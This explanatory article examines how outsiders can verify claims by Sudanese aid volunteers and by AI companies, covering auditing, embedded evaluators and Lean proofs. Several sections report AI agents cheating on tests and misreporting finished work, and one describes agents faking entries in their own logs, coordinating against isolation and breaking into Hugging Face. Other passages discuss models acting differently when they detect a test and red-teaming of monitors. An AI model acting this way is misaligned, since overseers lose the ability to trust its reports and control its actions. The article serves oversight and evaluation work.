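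One of the 15 volunteers Ali and colleagues interviewed said his team had written a project proposal themselves, then used an AI tool to organise it and put some of it into tables. The donor told the team it thought AI had written the whole proposal. The researchers point out that this does not show that the donor rejected the proposal, and they heard only the volunteer's side. They found their interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample does not represent all the groups. Other volunteers understandably worried about the same thing, because losing a donor's trust could mean closing a kitchen.

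A donor learns very little about honesty from the style of a proposal. Suppose that 10% of applicants are dishonest, and that 80% of the dishonest ones and 55% of the honest ones use AI. Learning that a team used AI should raise the donor's estimate that the team is dishonest only from 10% to about 14%. A donor who rejects every proposal that sounds machine-written would mostly reject honest teams, and would favour those with a fluent English speaker or enough money to hire one. Dishonest applicants could get past the rule by making their prose less polished.

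Ali and colleagues advise donors to distinguish between using AI to translate or edit and inventing facts, and to judge a proposal by the evidence for its claims. If a report describes a kitchen that has already opened, a donor can ask for dated photographs, compare receipts with market prices, or have someone visit a few randomly chosen sites. An honest report may still not match its budget. One volunteer described designing a project at 600, 800 or 1,000 dollars and finding within a week that prices and exchange rates had changed.

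The war makes even a random sample risky. An auditor needs a list of the people who received help to draw the sample, and that list could endanger everyone on it if the wrong people got it. A volunteer who runs services for women told the researchers that she would never put such a list into an AI tool. Another, who had worked on the front lines, used to hide his phone or leave it at the hospital because he felt that having one was "itself a crime". Donors can reduce the danger by leaving the list with the local group and sending only randomly chosen row numbers. A trusted person nearby then checks those entries. The donor has to trust that the group did not change the list or replace the person checking it, but recipients would face a much greater risk if an auditor insisted on holding their names.

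## Can outsiders check claims that AI systems are safe and beneficial?

Outsiders have trouble checking claims that AI agents are safe and speed up science and software development, because the companies that build them control the models and logs and employ most of the people who understand them. Checking an agent's everyday work can also be hard. A donor can send someone to see whether a kitchen in Sudan is serving meals, but people who hand work to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, often see only its final message, such as a report that a fault is fixed and every test now passes.

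### Reports of work that never happened

A model writes its closing message the same way it writes any other text, so the message can describe work the model didn't do. Training can encourage this. Developers have a model attempt thousands of tasks, and software rewards the attempts that score well. If the score depends on passing tests, an attempt that repairs the program and an attempt that tampers with the tests earn the same reward, while an admission of failure earns nothing.

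A model may also describe something it never received. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from a test in which it removed the images from questions about scientific charts. An earlier model, o3, still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, although OpenAI was testing its own products.

Evidence on longer tasks comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the study. At least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary whose exact figures deserve some caution. It also describes an agent that widened a confidence interval so that a cheated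 solution would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. If a project depends on five such tasks, and cheating on one is independent of cheating on another, the chance that all five successes are honest is at most

0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42.

Cheating also makes test scores ambiguous. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if every pass counts, 50% if those ten count as failures, and about 56% if the evaluator excludes them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test before it went online.

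Someone who asked an agent to repair a program can rerun the tests on a copy the agent could not alter, and add a few tests it never saw. This takes minutes for a small program. But there is no ready-made test for a summary of 400 documents, so checking it means reading many of them.

### A model that rates its maker's research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models for the ratings behind this estimate.

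A model might give too much credit to work like its own, but a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise. People led nearly all the work in February, so if the rater wrongly credited Claude with 20% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 20%.

The error could have grown, though, because borderline projects probably became more common as Claude did more of the work. In these projects, Claude wrote almost everything and a person made the important decisions. A rater that got February's easy cases right could get many of these wrong. Outsiders could check by having people rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's ratings, but they would need Anthropic's internal records.

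### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders from nonprofits investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how software would score their test.

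The three worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They received the messages and about 1,300 logs of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

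To test whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the log of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their logs were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The extra visits made a big difference. OpenAI had planned only two days, and until the third visit the investigators had only about 285 logs and mistook an agent's name for a phase of a project.

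This check compared one set of OpenAI's records with another, so it could not reveal activity missing from both. Some agents had also faked entries in their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found fakes in about 7% of the logs, all of them small and obvious, but could not rule out more convincing ones.

The logs were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. A third described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

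The central finding, that the agents coordinated on a large scale, is probably correct, because the investigators could read many of the messages themselves. But the agreed scope left out much of what someone would need to judge whether OpenAI's systems are safe now. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned fixes would work. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, but the investigators did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

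OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outsiders' report except the general terms of their work. The outsiders wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. They also said they knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

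In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He still has to prove that. Unlike invited investigators, though, a court can order a company to hand over documents.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

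Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

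On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

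| Arrangement | Access | What the outsiders may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | A report from which OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
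| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complaining that none of the four outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team from Apollo, one of the assessors, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent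 at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has set different terms for each assessor. The blog thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, researchers who read about the case have a new reason to avoid evaluators.

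Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. That right is valuable because a refusal can be evidence, though OpenAI might only be protecting a trade secret.

Even with full access, a clean test result can be weak evidence. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models behave differently when they show awareness of being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals the tendency 90% of the time if the model behaves as it would in real use. A clean result then lowers the probability of the tendency to about 2%. If the model recognises the test 70% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 15%. Evaluators therefore want records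 of how a model behaved in ordinary work as well as in tests.

Outsiders can also test safeguards by trying to get past them. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing this to the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of its work. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's system in March. As with dam inspections, results like these are better evidence of how well a safeguard works than a long period without alarms.

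### Who picks the auditor, and who pays?

METR does not take payment from companies for these assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, during the Hugging Face investigation. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it.

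Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to the Argentine report *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026). Many American banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees. But they can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some of these factories to receive randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard,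 and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than measuring the risk from an AI model, so an auditor of AI has more room to resolve doubts in the client's favor.

The White House accord of 29 September leaves safety checks to the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The public may never see the auditor's report. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no government-appointed auditor or single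 testing method. CNBC found that funding, access and reporting were still unsettled weeks later.

Earlier promises had a similar gap. In 2023 seven companies agreed with President Joe Biden's administration to some outside oversight, but the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing, according to Macau Daily Times' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*. The new accord's signatories at least acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

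*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's audit law for developers of the most advanced models. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge, but it does not guarantee a good audit. American law required the energy company Enron to have its accounts audited when it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect the auditors. To judge an AI audit law, readers need to know whether it has similar rules on conflicts of interest and whether the auditor's findings become public.

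### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives two main reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some details would help people misuse its models, and others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. A full description of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would help people get around it, and rivals would want to copy a successful training method.

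Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

A company can show confidential evidence to outside reviewers, who then publish their verdict. In the spring, METR reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, as well as a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Readers learned that the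 argument was weak without seeing the removed passages, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

This works less well when the confidential information is also the evidence outsiders need. OpenAI removed some of the explanation of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face incident, citing intellectual property. Those details could help a competitor, but they could also help explain why the agents behaved as they did. The investigators marked the omission in their text, so readers at least knew something was missing.

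Secrecy can also hide mistakes from the company that keeps the secret. In August Anthropic disclosed that an automated filter concerned with chemical and biological weapons, one of its safeguards, had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, since outsiders would probably not have found out. But its earlier assurances about the filter were wrong, apparently in good faith, and few people could have corrected them.

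### Proofs that a computer can check

Claims of benefit are easiest to check when an AI system produces a mathematical proof. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

A proof in Lean spells out every step in a form that a small program, called the kernel, can check against fixed rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, shows that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), and names the rule that permits each step. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Anyone can download Lean and repeat the check, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an error-prone model wrote the proof.

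People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless author could therefore prove a different statement from the one intended. The author may also have assumed something that still needs proof, but Lean can list the assumptions behind any result. For a long proof, reading the main statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the whole argument.

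Without a formal proof, readers depend on experts to check the result. OpenAI warned that its results without formal proofs could contain errors. Expert checking can be very slow, even when the author is a respected mathematician. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal proof, which they finished in 2014.

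Selection also affects checked and unchecked proofs differently. Even if OpenAI published only its best manuscripts, each proof that passes the kernel is still correct. An unchecked proof is more doubtful if it is the most impressive of thousands of attempts, because the selection favours errors that look like breakthroughs. The published collection does not show how often the model fails in either case. A kernel also cannot test whether a correct theorem is useful to anyone.

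### More code, but how much more software?

No such checker exists for most claims about productivity. In June Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). That figure doesn't measure how much faster or better the work became. In August Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

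Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the upper figure, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3).

Part of the explanation may be that coding is only one stage of making software. If a fraction *p* of the work is coding, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, output rises by a factor of

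1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / 2.8).

With *p* = 0.36 this comes to 1.30, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The calculation equates activity with speed, so it may overstate the speedup, since some of the extra activity may be worthless. But Anthropic has described the same bottleneck, with people now unable to review code as fast as Claude writes it. It is harder to explain this way why downloads haven't risen to match. The additional software may be less useful, or users may have only so much time to try new programs.

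Workers' impressions are also a weak check on claims that AI helps them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, and by early 2026 METR thought the tools probably did save time. But it could no longer measure the saving reliably, partly because many programmers did not want to work without AI.
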